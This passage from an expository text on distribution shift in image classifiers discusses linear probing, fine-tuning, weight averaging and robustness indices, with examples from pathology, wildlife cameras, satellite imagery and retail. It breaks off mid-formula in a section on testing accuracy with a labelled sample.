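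Training on images in the right style may also not be enough. The Quickdraw results show that a model can handle a style well for some classes and fail almost completely for others. A shop that wants to classify line drawings of its products would need to know whether the training data included line drawings of those products, or at least whether the model can apply what it learned from photographs of them.

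A model may even have trained on similar images without learning to connect them with the right class. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, using OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M. For each image in five benchmarks, including Office-Home, DomainNet and PACS, they measured how closely its features matched those of a short text naming the correct class. They discarded the lowest-scoring images, many of which had wrong labels, and the few highest-scoring ones, which often contained the object's written name. They divided the rest into well-matched and poorly matched images.

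| Classifier | Well-matched images | Poorly matched images |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, zero-shot | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| OpenCLIP fine-tuned on other domains with a method called CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| OpenCLIP fine-tuned on all domains, including the target | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Some difference between the columns is inevitable, because zero-shot classification relies on the same match between image and text that determined the groups. The poorly matched images were also harder for a model trained on the target domain (last row). But the zero-shot model was 12 points below that model on well-matched images and almost 28 points below it on poorly matched ones. Fine-tuning on other domains narrowed both gaps, though a gap of almost 19 points remained on the poorly matched images.

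Teterwak and colleagues also found the most similar LAION-400M image for each test image. After fine-tuning on other domains, this similarity predicted accuracy much less well than the match between image and text did. Having similar pictures in the training data is therefore not enough to show that a model will classify an image correctly. The match between image and text tended to be worse when the object took up little of the picture. For example, a photograph of a child's whole bedroom was more likely to match the label "bed" poorly, although bedrooms are not rare on the web.

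## Whether the lost accuracy comes from the features or the classifier

When a backbone was trained on similar images and a probe still misclassifies them, the features may lack the necessary information, or the probe may give it too little weight. To find out which, one can freeze the backbone, train a new linear classifier on labelled target images, and test it on other target images.

Suppose a probe trained on source images scores 60% on the target domain and a probe retrained on target images scores 75%. A whole network trained on the same target images scores 82%. Then

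82 − 60 = (75 − 60) + (82 − 75) = 15 + 7.

The original classifier accounts for 15 points of the lost accuracy, because a linear probe trained on the same features recovered them. The other seven points depend on information that the probe could not extract from those features. Seven points is an upper estimate of the loss due to the features, since the probe may have had too few labeled examples. Barbu and colleagues' retraining test on ObjectNet had this problem, because accuracy was still rising at 64 images per class.

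### Features that are already good enough

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, ran this experiment on standard domain generalization benchmarks. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on every domain but one and froze it. Next, they trained a new linear classifier on images from all domains, including the one left out, and tested it on other images from that domain. For comparison, they also trained the entire network on all domains.

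The new classifier beat the best methods that used no target labels by roughly 10 to 15 points. It usually came close to the fully trained network and sometimes beat it, though on a few domains it fell about five points short. Most of the recoverable loss therefore came from the classifier. Because this was a single classifier for all the domains, the result also suggests that *λ*, the term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound that nobody can estimate without target labels, was small for these features.

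The features first needed some fine-tuning on the task. When Rosenfeld and colleagues used the original pretrained features instead, a linear classifier trained with target labels did not reliably do well. They also argue that a small number of target labels would be enough, but they trained on 80% of each domain, which is about 48 images per class for an average Office-Home domain.

Finding the better classifier without target labels is much harder. The paper's own method rescales each domain's features so that they vary equally in all directions, and it requires the classifier to score all classes equally on a domain's average features. For a new domain, it uses the average of the training domains' adjustments. On Office-Home, this raised mean accuracy from 66.0% to 69.2% with the same frozen features, a small part of the accuracy that could be recovered with target labels.

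### When the classifier relies on the background

The case for blaming the classifier is strongest when it has learned a shortcut. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied this on two datasets in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training pictures, and the smallest of the four combinations of bird and background has only 56 pictures. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 1% of the pictures show blond men.

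They trained a ResNet-50 as usual, then replaced its last layer with one trained on a small set containing equal numbers of each combination. The table gives accuracy on the worst combination and average accuracy over all combinations, weighted by their frequency in the training set.

| Last layer | Waterbirds: worst | Waterbirds: average | CelebA: worst | CelebA: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
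| Retrained | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

Average accuracy falls because the background is a useful clue when it matches the bird 95% of the time. A user who expects the same mixture in future would be better off with a classifier that still uses the background.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested how much a network had learned about birds after training on pictures in which the background always matched the type of bird. It scored 38.4% on the worst combination of bird and background, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Pretraining on ImageNet, which has many birds, must have helped. In another test, they used a network that had not been pretrained. Its training pictures showed a handwritten digit above a car or truck, and the digit always predicted the class. Even a new classifier trained on balanced data could not identify the vehicles well from that network's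 features.

The choice of images for retraining matters more than the retraining itself. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why last-layer retraining had sometimes seemed to work even with unbalanced data. They expected the geometry of the features to explain this, but their experiments didn't support that. Retraining brought large improvements when the new set had a better balance of groups than the original training set, and none when the balance was the same. Some methods that don't use group labels improve the balance indirectly, by giving more weight to images that the original network gets wrong. So labelling images of waterbirds on land would help fix a bird classifier much more than labelling additional images of waterbirds on water.

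Changes of style are harder to assess. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on ordinary photographs and copies given the texture of paintings. Accuracy on artistic renditions rose only from 23.8% to 27.2%. Training the whole network on the same pictures gave 27.6%, so the fixed features were not what limited the new layer's accuracy. Training on real, labelled renditions might have helped more. The features did need to change for blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged photographs, where the new layer raised accuracy from 39.8% to 40.7% and training the whole network raised it to 45.7%.

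### How fine-tuning can distort good features

Fine-tuning the whole network on the source domain, the obvious way to change the features, often gives worse results on the target domain than a linear probe. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) found this by comparing the two methods on ten shifts, using CLIP and other pretrained networks.

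| Method | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The probe and the fine-tuned network differed most when trained on DomainNet's sketches and tested on its photographs, clip art and paintings, where the probe scored 79.7% and the fine-tuned network 55.5%. Fine-tuning did better on ImageNetV2 and on a re-collection of CIFAR-10, both of which closely copy the source domain.

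A small example, adapted from the paper, shows how this can happen. Each image consists of two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the correct output is 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂. The backbone computes one feature, *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂, and the classifier multiplies it by *v*. Pretraining has set *b*₁ and *b*₂ to 1, which is ideal. *x*₂ is always zero in the source images but varies in the target images.

A linear probe can change only *v*. It learns *v* = 2 from the source images, and the output is then correct for every image in both domains.

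Fine-tuning starts with *v* = 0 and changes *v* and *b*₁ together, but it never changes *b*₂ because *x*₂ is zero throughout training. With very small steps, training ends at *b*₁ ≈ 1.60 and *v* ≈ 1.25. Their product is 2, so the source outputs are correct. But a target image with *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1 gets an output of 1.25 instead of 2. The output is too small because the classifier has adjusted to a feature that grew in the source direction but not in the other.

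Stopping early would not help here, because *v* climbs from 0 to 1.25 and never gets closer to 2 than that. Kumar and colleagues prove a version of this for two-layer linear networks with good pretrained features. In their experiments, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% even when stopped at the point with the best target accuracy, while the probe, tuned in the same way, averaged 67.1%. They also found that features moved more for source images than for target images on a dataset of animals, but only by about 13%, which is weak support for the explanation.

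The remedy is to train a linear probe first and start fine-tuning from it. In the example, *v* then starts at 2, so the error is zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. Real features are imperfect, so fine-tuning still changes them, but 10 to 100 times less than when it starts from a random classifier. This two-stage method had the best average accuracy in both domains and takes about the same amount of computing. Preserving the features helps only if they are good. With features from an older pretraining method, ordinary fine-tuning could beat the probe on the target domain too.

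These results are compatible with those of Rosenfeld and colleagues, whose fine-tuned features were good enough for new domains, because their classifier was trained with target labels. In the example, the distorted feature still carries *x*₂ in full, and a classifier trained on target images that vary only in *x*₂ would learn *v* = 2. Fine-tuning can therefore make the classifier fit target images less well without removing information from the features.

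### Averaging the old and new weights

Another remedy needs no change to the training. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned CLIP and then averaged each of its weights with the original value:

*θ* = (1 − *α*) *θ*₀ + *α* *θ*₁,

where *θ*₀ holds the original weights, *θ*₁ the fine-tuned ones, and *α* is usually 0.5. They call this WiSE-FT. The table gives results for a large CLIP model on ImageNet and on five shifted test sets, including ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch.

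| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| New linear classifier | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Zero-shot and fine-tuned, averaged | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The averaged network does better on both measures than either of the networks it combines. When the two differ only in their linear classifiers, the reason is fairly clear, because averaging the weights is the same as averaging the class scores. The two classifiers make different mistakes. The fine-tuned one tends to be more confident on ImageNet and the zero-shot one on shifted images, so the better classifier usually determines the prediction when they disagree.

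That argument doesn't apply to whole networks. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from separate random starts gives a network that does no better than guessing. Accuracy remains high for every weighted average of the original CLIP and the fine-tuned model, seemingly because fine-tuning keeps the weights close enough to the original, but Wortsman and colleagues leave the exact reason open.

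Averaging also reduces the risk of choosing a learning rate that does poorly on shifted images. Two learning rates with ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other had accuracies up to eight points apart on shifted images, and someone with only source images could not have known which to prefer.

Later methods try to preserve robustness during fine-tuning. In *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025) compared six earlier methods on three CLIP backbones. The fine-tuned network beat zero-shot CLIP on shifted images in only three of the 18 combinations. Their new method heavily alters the training images and penalises the network if its outputs on the altered images move away from the original CLIP's. It also penalises different predictions for an image and its altered copy. With CLIP ViT-B/16, ordinary fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 81.3%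 but lowered average accuracy on shifted images from 59.4% to 54.1%. The new method reached 83.3% on ImageNet and 63.0% on shifted images.

The more elaborate method beat zero-shot CLIP on shifted images with all three backbones, by 2.4 to 3.6 points. Weight averaging, which is simpler, had gained 3.5 points with a larger CLIP on a different group of test sets. Yuan and colleagues leave weight averaging out of their main comparison, so it is unclear whether the more elaborate method improves on it.

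### Taking features from an earlier layer

All these methods take the features from the end of the network, but a probe can use any layer. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, trained probes on each layer of networks that others had trained. They trained the probes without target images, but chose the layer using labelled validation images from the target domain. Using the best earlier layer raised worst-group accuracy from 79.4% to 87.1% on Waterbirds and from 56.0% to 82.0% on CelebA.

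They suggest that the last layer is too specialised to the training images. For each group, they compared the distance between training and test images with the distances among the training images. In the last layer, test images from rare groups, such as blond men, were unusually far from the training images of the same group. This effect was much weaker in earlier layers.

On Waterbirds, plenty of target labels removed the difference between the last layer (93.9%) and the one before it (94.0%), so the last layer already contained the information needed. But on coloured digits, where the link between colour and class changes, an earlier layer of a ResNet still beat the last by 16.8 points with abundant target labels. On damaged CIFAR-10 pictures, the advantage was 6.3 points. For vision transformers, the type of network used in most current backbones, Uselis and Oh found advantages of at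 most 1.3 points in the same tests.

In *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at one vision transformer with 86 million parameters, pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet. They trained probes on labelled images from each of 11 datasets. The last layers did well on flowers and pets, but the middle layers did better on data less like the pretraining images. Fine-tuning the network on a dataset made the last layer best again. They attribute this to layers closer to the output specialising more in the training task, which helps with similar images but discards details that other images need.

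The position within a layer mattered too. Each transformer layer has a step that expands 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a simple nonlinear function and compresses the result back to 768. The table compares the layer's usual output with the expanded numbers, each taken from its best layer.

| Dataset | Usual output | Expanded numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 96.62% | 91.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.07% | 85.30% |
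| CIFAR-10 with motion blur | 67.75% | 71.15% |
| CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 58.20% | 61.85% |
| DomainNet sketches | 32.99% | 34.90% |

The gains on the last three are modest, and having four times as many inputs is itself an advantage for a probe. Odonnat and colleagues also ranked the datasets by how well the fine-tuned network did on them, which mixes shift with difficulty, since noisy pictures are hard for any network. An earlier layer is easy to try, but it is hard to know which one to use without target labels, and the wrong choice can lower accuracy by several points.

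### What target labels can repair

A few target labels can repair a classifier that gives the wrong weight to information already in the features. This wrong weighting seems to account for most of the recoverable loss on Waterbirds, CelebA and the benchmarks that Rosenfeld and colleagues used. The number of labels needed varies a lot. One labelled webcam image per category made a clear difference in the 2013 experiments, while on ObjectNet eight images per class recovered 10 points and 64 recovered 21. When labels are very scarce, classifying from an earlier layer may work better. Uselis and Oh's ResNets gained 5.7 points on Waterbirds and 3.4 on CelebA this way, with 3% or less of the available target labels.

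Once the last layer's accuracy levels off below that of a network trained in full on the same images, more labels for that layer will not help much. The backbone then needs to be replaced or trained further. Damaged photographs gave the clearest example, since training a new last layer gained less than a point, while retraining the whole network gained six. Another example is the pretrained features that Rosenfeld and colleagues tested for comparison, which had never been fitted to the task. Labelled images from other domains were enough to improve those features, so correcting a backbone does not always require target images.

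## Results from hospitals, wildlife cameras, satellites and shops

Labelled target images can repair many classifiers, but a hospital or nature reserve may have no labelled images when it starts using a classifier. It then depends on how well the classifier already works on its images. Most of the evidence on this comes from field data, meaning images that hospitals, cameras or satellites collected during ordinary work and researchers later used for tests. Few studies have followed a classifier through routine use.

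### How a laboratory marks its slides

Before a pathologist examines a tumour under the microscope, a laboratory cuts a thin slice of the tissue and stains it. The usual dyes are haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin, which turns most other structures pink. A scanner then produces a digital image, and software divides it into small squares called patches. Laboratories cut and stain tissue differently and use different scanners, so their images differ slightly in colour and sharpness for reasons unrelated to the disease.

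Most recent classifiers for these slides use backbones pretrained on pathology images, often with DINOv2's training method. This pretraining uses no diagnoses and favours features that capture any recurring pattern, including a laboratory's stain, which appears in all of that laboratory's slides.

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten pathology backbones in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* and found that the medical centre an image came from was easy to identify from the backbones' features. They used 2,000 patches from five medical centres in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection. The patches covered cancers of the breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach, and each centre supplied at least three of the five types.

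For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar features, its nearest neighbours. Their *robustness index* is

*R* = (neighbours with the same cancer type) ÷ (neighbours from the same centre),

with both counts added up over all patches. Only one backbone, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 had the lowest score that they quote, 0.74. A linear classifier trained on Phikon-v2's features identified the centre of 99.3% of patches.

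An index of 1 is a low standard, because neighbours picked at random would also give about 1 in this dataset, where the five centres and the five cancer types have the same group sizes. Phikon-v2's features had a low index but gave 83.0% accuracy on cancer type, compared with 75.4% for UNI2-h, whose index was 0.93. De Jong and colleagues suspect that some of this accuracy comes from recognising the centre and would be lost at a new one. Their test can't confirm or rule this out, because all five centres appear in both the training and test images.

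They also examined the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each patch the most common label among the most similar training patches. They looked at cases where it confused breast and colon cancer, the two types that all five centres had supplied. If the centre had no influence, a fifth of the training patches responsible for an error would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. The share was higher for every backbone. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest training patches came from the same centre.

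This is good evidence that the centre influences which wrong answer the classifier gives, but weaker evidence about how many errors the centre causes. Some patches contain too little tissue detail to identify the cancer, so a classifier would get them wrong with any features. Their nearest wrong neighbours could still come from the same centre.

### PathoROB and what the index measures

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen later helped to build PathoROB, a public benchmark for the same problem. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that led the work with the company Aignostics, the benchmark covers 34 medical centres and about 100,000 patches. The researchers tested 20 backbones and could identify the hospital from the features with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one example, a classifier labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital it had associated with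 healthy tissue.

PathoROB uses a different formula for the robustness index. It ignores neighbours that share both the class and the centre, since they fit either explanation, and computes

RI = SO ÷ (SO + OS),

where SO counts neighbours of the same class from other centres and OS counts neighbours of other classes from the same centre. The result lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that, of a patch's 50 neighbours, 30 share both its class and its centre, eight share only the class and 12 share only the centre. The older formula gives 38 ÷ 42, or about 0.90, which looks close to balanced. PathoROB's gives 8 ÷ 20, or 0.40, which shows more clearly that the centre dominates.

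Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) report in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* that the 20 backbones scored between 0.463 and 0.877. Backbones pretrained on more data tended to score higher. Standardising the stain colours and correcting the features for each centre reduced but did not eliminate the loss of accuracy across centres.

Backbones that recognise tumours almost equally well can have very different index values. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, show this with Camelyon, a collection of lymph-node patches from Dutch hospitals. They used each patch's nearest neighbours to predict whether it contained tumour and which hospital it came from. The table includes DINOv2, which was not pretrained specifically for pathology. The accuracies weight each class equally.

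| Backbone | Robustness index | Tumour or normal | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.806 | 98.8% | 95.7% |
| UNI2-h | 0.515 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| UNI | 0.108 | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.019 | 95.4% | 99.9% |
| DINOv2 | 0.561 | 91.9% | 91.2% |

UNI's index is about a fifth of UNI2-h's, but its tumour accuracy is only 0.4 points lower. One reason is that most of a patch's closest neighbours share both its class and its hospital. These neighbours lead to correct predictions but don't count towards the index. Grisi and colleagues found that only 10% to 46% of Camelyon patches had any neighbours that counted.

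Their proposed margin covers every patch and compares the distance to the nearest patches of the same class from other hospitals with the distance to the nearest patches of another class from the same hospital. For every pathology backbone, the hospital mattered more than the tissue in some patches, from 9.2% with GenBio-PathFM to 99.3% with Hibou-L. Backbones with better margins also lost less accuracy when a linear probe could use the hospital as a shortcut to the label.

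A low index or margin therefore signals a risk when one hospital supplies most of the tumours in the training data. It is less informative about a hospital absent from the training data, because there are no training patches from that hospital for its patches to lie close to in feature space. They might still lie close to training patches from a laboratory with a similar scanner. With Phikon-v2, for example, the features of three Camelyon hospitals that used the same scanner model formed a single cluster.

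### Fine-tuning that raises the index

Two studies fine-tuned pathology backbones to make them less sensitive to stains and scanners. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) at the company Waiv raised the average PathoROB index of ten backbones from 0.72 to 0.87, but they do not describe their training method. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes its training method in full and provides the code.

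That recipe uses PLISM, a dataset of 46 tissue types stained with 13 procedures and imaged on seven scanners. Given a patch from one combination of stain and scanner, the network learns to pick out the matching patch among 900 candidates from another combination. All the candidates share the same stain and scanner, so only the tissue can identify the match. Training leaves the original weights fixed and adjusts only a set of added weights, equal to less than 5% of the network.

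The table compares the index with nearest-neighbour accuracy before and after this training. Both are averages over PathoROB's three test collections.

| Backbone | Index before | Index after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 | 0.836 | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.907 | 96.8% | 96.3% |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.908 | 96.2% | 96.5% |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 | 0.906 | 96.4% | 96.1% |
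| Virchow2 | 0.861 | 0.909 | 96.4% | 96.2% |

The index rose for every backbone, while accuracy barely changed. The researchers also used the index to decide when to stop training, so its rise somewhat overstates the improvement. The accuracy figures don't measure performance at a new hospital, because a patch's neighbours may come from the same hospital.

A closer approximation is the share of correct-class images among neighbours from other centres. After fine-tuning, this share fell slightly for Virchow2, from 95.2% to 94.3%, and for H-optimus-0, from 95.0% to 93.3%. For Midnight-12k, it rose slightly on at least two of the three collections. These changes are hard to interpret, because fine-tuning also brings more images from other centres into the neighbourhood, including less similar ones. But there is no sign of a large improvement across centres to match the rise in the index.

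Results were better on other tasks in the same study, in which classifiers predicted properties of tumours, such as gene mutations, from whole slides. Their performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Average AUC over 38 tasks rose for all seven backbones, by 0.009 to 0.038. Filiot and colleagues also found that the average score over 63 slide-level tasks rose, from 54.9 to 56.6. They report a 43% improvement in overall performance, but that figure comes from the backbones' rankings, so it greatly exaggerates the change in scores.

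Accuracy on one set of TCGA images with 32 classes fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of five points. In TCGA, a slide's source can reveal the type of cancer, so the fine-tuned backbones may have lost a shortcut that would have been useless elsewhere. They may also have lost information about the tissue. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, which have opposite implications for a new hospital.

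Neither study directly shows that diagnoses become more accurate at new centres. Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that their index does not directly measure how well specific tasks withstand a shift. A better test would train the same probe on both versions of a backbone with data from some hospitals, then compare their accuracy on data from another. Koh and colleagues' tumour images are split by hospital in this way, and the 23-point drop for a standard network leaves plenty of room for improvement.

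### Differences between slides from one hospital

Distribution shift can occur even between patients at the same hospital. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven pathology backbones on prostate patches from nine slides, each from a different patient at one hospital. The task was mainly to distinguish benign tissue from two grades of cancer that can call for different treatment.

A nearest-neighbour classifier trained on patches from the same slide as the test patches scored 71.5% to 79.6%, depending on the backbone. When trained on patches from the other eight slides, it scored only 47.2% to 59.7%, even with about ten times as many training patches. The same-slide classifier is a rough reference for training on the target data, so slide difficulty alone does not explain the gap.

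Much of this loss may come from class frequencies, however. The most common class makes up between 35% and 74% of a slide's patches. Always guessing each slide's most common class would give an average accuracy of about 55%, higher than six of the seven backbones achieved across slides. A classifier trained on the same slide can learn these frequencies from the slide's labels. Nine slides are also too few to rank the backbones reliably. Still, HistoEncoder, the backbone whose features best revealed which slide a patch came from, had the highest accuracy across slides, so a recognisable source again did not predict a larger loss.

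Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, made five artificial domains by grouping patches with similar features. They trained linear probes on four domains and tested them on the fifth. Large and mid-sized pathology backbones lost about 0.07 in AUC on average compared with a random split of the patches, while some older or smaller networks lost as much as 0.36. Better backbones reduced the loss, but networks with more than about 600 million parameters had no clear further advantage. The domains did not correspond to hospitals, so the loss at a real hospital could be quite different.

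*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (2026) reports more encouraging results from controlled changes of stain and scanner on slides of soft tissue tumours. Several backbones, including UNI-v2 and Virchow, performed well despite these changes, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains. This may be an inexpensive precaution for a hospital network that can restain or rescan some of its slides.

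### Wildlife cameras at new locations

Ecologists use field cameras that take a picture whenever something moves. Each camera photographs the same trees and rocks for months, and a classifier can learn to associate that background with the species that often appear there. Koh and colleagues therefore included a test in WILDS in which the training and test images come from different cameras. Their ResNet-50's F1 score, averaged over species, was 47.0 on new images from the training cameras and 31.0 on images from new cameras.

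*WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) gives more recent figures for CLIP-based backbones. It uses Terra Incognita, a 16-class collection of camera images from the south-western United States. The trained classifiers in the table all learned from one set of its cameras. WildCLIP is a version of CLIP with the image network retrained on wildlife pictures, and the WildIng method adds descriptions of each animal written by other AI models.

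| Classifier | Training cameras | New cameras | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 39.1% | 34.7% | 4.5 |
| CLIP, linear probe | 78.1% | 67.2% | 10.9 |
| WildIng | 84.1% | 75.8% | 8.3 |
| WildCLIP | 91.7% | 84.5% | 7.2 |

Zero-shot CLIP was not trained on labels from any of these cameras, yet it was 4.5 points less accurate on images from the new ones. Those images are therefore probably harder or show a more difficult mix of animals, in which case some of the probe's 10.9-point drop would have occurred without any shift. Subtracting 4.5 from 10.9 would not reliably isolate the effect of the shift, because the two classifiers' accuracies differ so much.

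WildCLIP made fewer than half as many errors at the new cameras as the linear probe on CLIP's original features, so much of the probe's error was avoidable. Retraining the backbone on images from other cameras improved accuracy at the new ones, whereas Kumar and colleagues often found that fine-tuning reduced accuracy on the target data.

In the same paper, a small network added to CLIP and trained on images from the Serengeti in Africa scored 84.8% on Serengeti images and 16.2% on images from the new American cameras. But the Serengeti data has 46 classes, many of them animals that don't live in the United States, and the network was tested on American animals it had never trained on. CLIP without this training scored 34.7% on the same American images. Most of the fall therefore can't be attributed to a change in scenery, and training on African animals seems to have made CLIP worse at naming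 other ones.

### Separating species from scenery

Even when two sites have the same species, a change in their frequencies can lower accuracy while every animal looks the same as before. Let *p*ₖ be the share of species *k* among the images at the old site and *q*ₖ its share at the new one. Let *r*ₖ and *t*ₖ be the classifier's accuracy on that species at the old and new sites. The drop is then

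Σ *p*ₖ*r*ₖ − Σ *q*ₖ*t*ₖ = Σ (*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)*r*ₖ + Σ *q*ₖ(*r*ₖ − *t*ₖ).

The sum with *p*ₖ − *q*ₖ is the part due to frequencies, and the other sum is the part due to lower accuracy on the same species.

Suppose deer make up 90% of the animals at the old site and birds 10%, while the new site has equal numbers of each. The classifier recognises 95% of deer and 60% of birds at the old site, and 90% and 50% at the new one. Overall accuracy falls from 91.5% to 70.0%. If accuracy on each species had stayed the same, it would have fallen to 77.5%. The change in frequencies therefore accounts for 14 of the 21.5 points lost, and lower accuracy on each species for the other 7.5.

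Some of the 7.5 points could still come from harder pictures, such as more night-time images, so isolating the shift would also require a reference model trained on target data. The calculation needs enough labelled images of each species to estimate accuracy on that species. Averaging F1 over species, as Koh and colleagues did, stops common animals from dominating the score but doesn't fully remove the effect of how common each species is. If foxes are rarer at a new site, the same number of badgers mistaken for foxes makes up a larger share of the animals labelled "fox", which lowers the F1 score for foxes.

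### Satellite images of other years and countries

WILDS also contains a satellite dataset with 62 kinds of land use or building. Classifiers are trained on images from earlier years and scored by their accuracy on later images from the region where they do worst. Koh and colleagues' network scored 32.3%, or 48.6% when they added later images to the training set. Both scores are measured on later images, so the 16-point difference is a much better estimate of the effect of shift than the usual drop in accuracy from earlier to later images.

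Current general-purpose features have not clearly solved this problem. Even after the further training described in *Who Needs Labels?*, SigLIP 2's accuracy on the worst-scoring group of satellite images stayed below 40%. This result may not be directly comparable with those of Koh and colleagues, who trained a whole network, but it suggests that billions of web images are a poor substitute for suitable satellite images.

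Another WILDS dataset holds out whole countries. The task is to estimate the wealth of African villages and towns from satellite images, so the model predicts a number instead of a class. Koh and colleagues calculated the correlation between estimated and measured wealth separately for rural and urban areas and reported the lower one. It was 0.45 in countries absent from the training set and 0.60 when the training set included images from them. A system meant for countries without good surveys would have to work in places absent from its training set, and those countries would lack the data to measure how much worse it performed.

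### Catalogue photos and shoppers' phones

Matching a shopper's phone photo to a catalogue picture in an app is the modern form of the Amazon-to-Webcam test. The task is in some ways easier than the one in Office, because both pictures show the same product. But a shop may stock several flavours of soup in nearly identical tins, which are harder to tell apart than Office's 31 categories.

One could measure the effect of the shift from catalogue pictures to phone photos by matching a fixed set of test phone photos first to catalogue pictures, then to other phone photos of the same products, and comparing the accuracy. The other phone photos should come from different phones and shops than the test photos, because matching backgrounds could inflate the accuracy. A published comparison like this with CLIP, DINOv3 or SigLIP 2 features is hard to find, so the size of the accuracy loss for shops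 remains uncertain.

The closest results to the shop case concern broad categories. Zero-shot CLIP is about equally accurate on Office-Home's product and ordinary photos. This does not show whether its features retain information about the small print on a label when a shopper photographs it at an angle under shop lighting.

### Classifiers already in use

Conservation groups already use several wildlife classifiers to process millions of images. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) cites an evaluation he contributed to, which tested camera-image platforms on their users' own pictures. The platforms generally found a low to moderate share of the animals of each species, and the evaluators concluded that most users would still need to check the results. These deployed systems did not perform well on users' images, but without scores from their original test sites, we can't tell how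 much accuracy they had lost.

The best experimental classifier in a study of Canadian wildlife images was an older network pretrained on ImageNet. It was right 95.6% of the time at the training locations and 68.7% at new ones.

DeepFaune is a better example of a released classifier that stayed accurate on images from another source. A consortium of more than 50 French partners built it from its own camera images, and the version released in September 2026 uses a DINOv3 backbone. Fergus tested it on 20,212 images that volunteers had uploaded to MammalWeb, a British project. Its accuracy was only 56.5% when he required the exact species, but DeepFaune has no separate labels for red and grey squirrels and puts most birds in broad groups. When Fergus counted correct broader labels as right, its accuracy was 91.4%.

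The missing labels account for about 35 points, which better features alone could not recover. A poor result in a new country can therefore have little to do with how the images look. No score for French images on the same measure is available, so DeepFaune may still have done a few points worse on British images than on French ones. Users could also get results below 91.4%, because Fergus set the confidence threshold for naming an animal at 0.5, while DeepFaune's graphical interface uses 0.8 by default.

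To get the British labels, he fine-tuned an earlier DeepFaune classifier, based on DINOv2, with 42,719 cropped pictures of animals in 28 classes. The new system's exact-species accuracy was 88.8%, and starting from the DINOv3 version raised it to 90.6%. Training on a tenth of the pictures, about 150 per class on average, gave similar accuracy on MammalWeb and took about 22 minutes on one graphics processor. The unmodified classifier remained slightly better at DeepFaune's original, broader task.

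Some of the test cameras may also have supplied training images. Fergus found exact copies of 1,039 test images in his archive and removed every sequence that contained one, but other pictures from the same cameras could remain. He repeated the test with 1,850 images from contributors who had no copies in the archive. On DeepFaune's broader labels, the original and both fine-tuned classifiers scored between 89.9% and 90.6%, so having seen the test cameras in training probably contributed little to their accuracy.

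The high average gives almost no evidence that the model can tell red squirrels from grey ones, which was the project's motivation. The test set contained only three pictures of red squirrels, all from a single visit to one camera. Britain protects red squirrels and treats grey ones as invasive, so a device that traps or feeds only one species must tell them apart.

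## Deciding whether a classifier can be used in a new setting

Published results such as DeepFaune's can help in choosing which classifier to try, but they come from other people's cameras and other mixes of classes. The most reliable test is to label a random sample of images from the new setting and count how many the classifier gets right.

Suppose a chain of 20 stores wants its ceiling cameras to recognise products in 40 categories and alert staff when something is on the wrong shelf. The classifier is a linear probe on a frozen backbone, trained on catalogue photos, and it scores 96% on held-out photos from the same catalogue. Before anyone tests it on camera images, the managers decide that the system is worth having only if it is at least 90% accurate overall and at least 80% accurate in every store. Setting these minimums first makes it harder for them to justify accepting a poor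 result later.

### Testing on a random labelled sample

If a classifier's true accuracy is *p* and the sample has *n* independent images, the 95% margin of error is about

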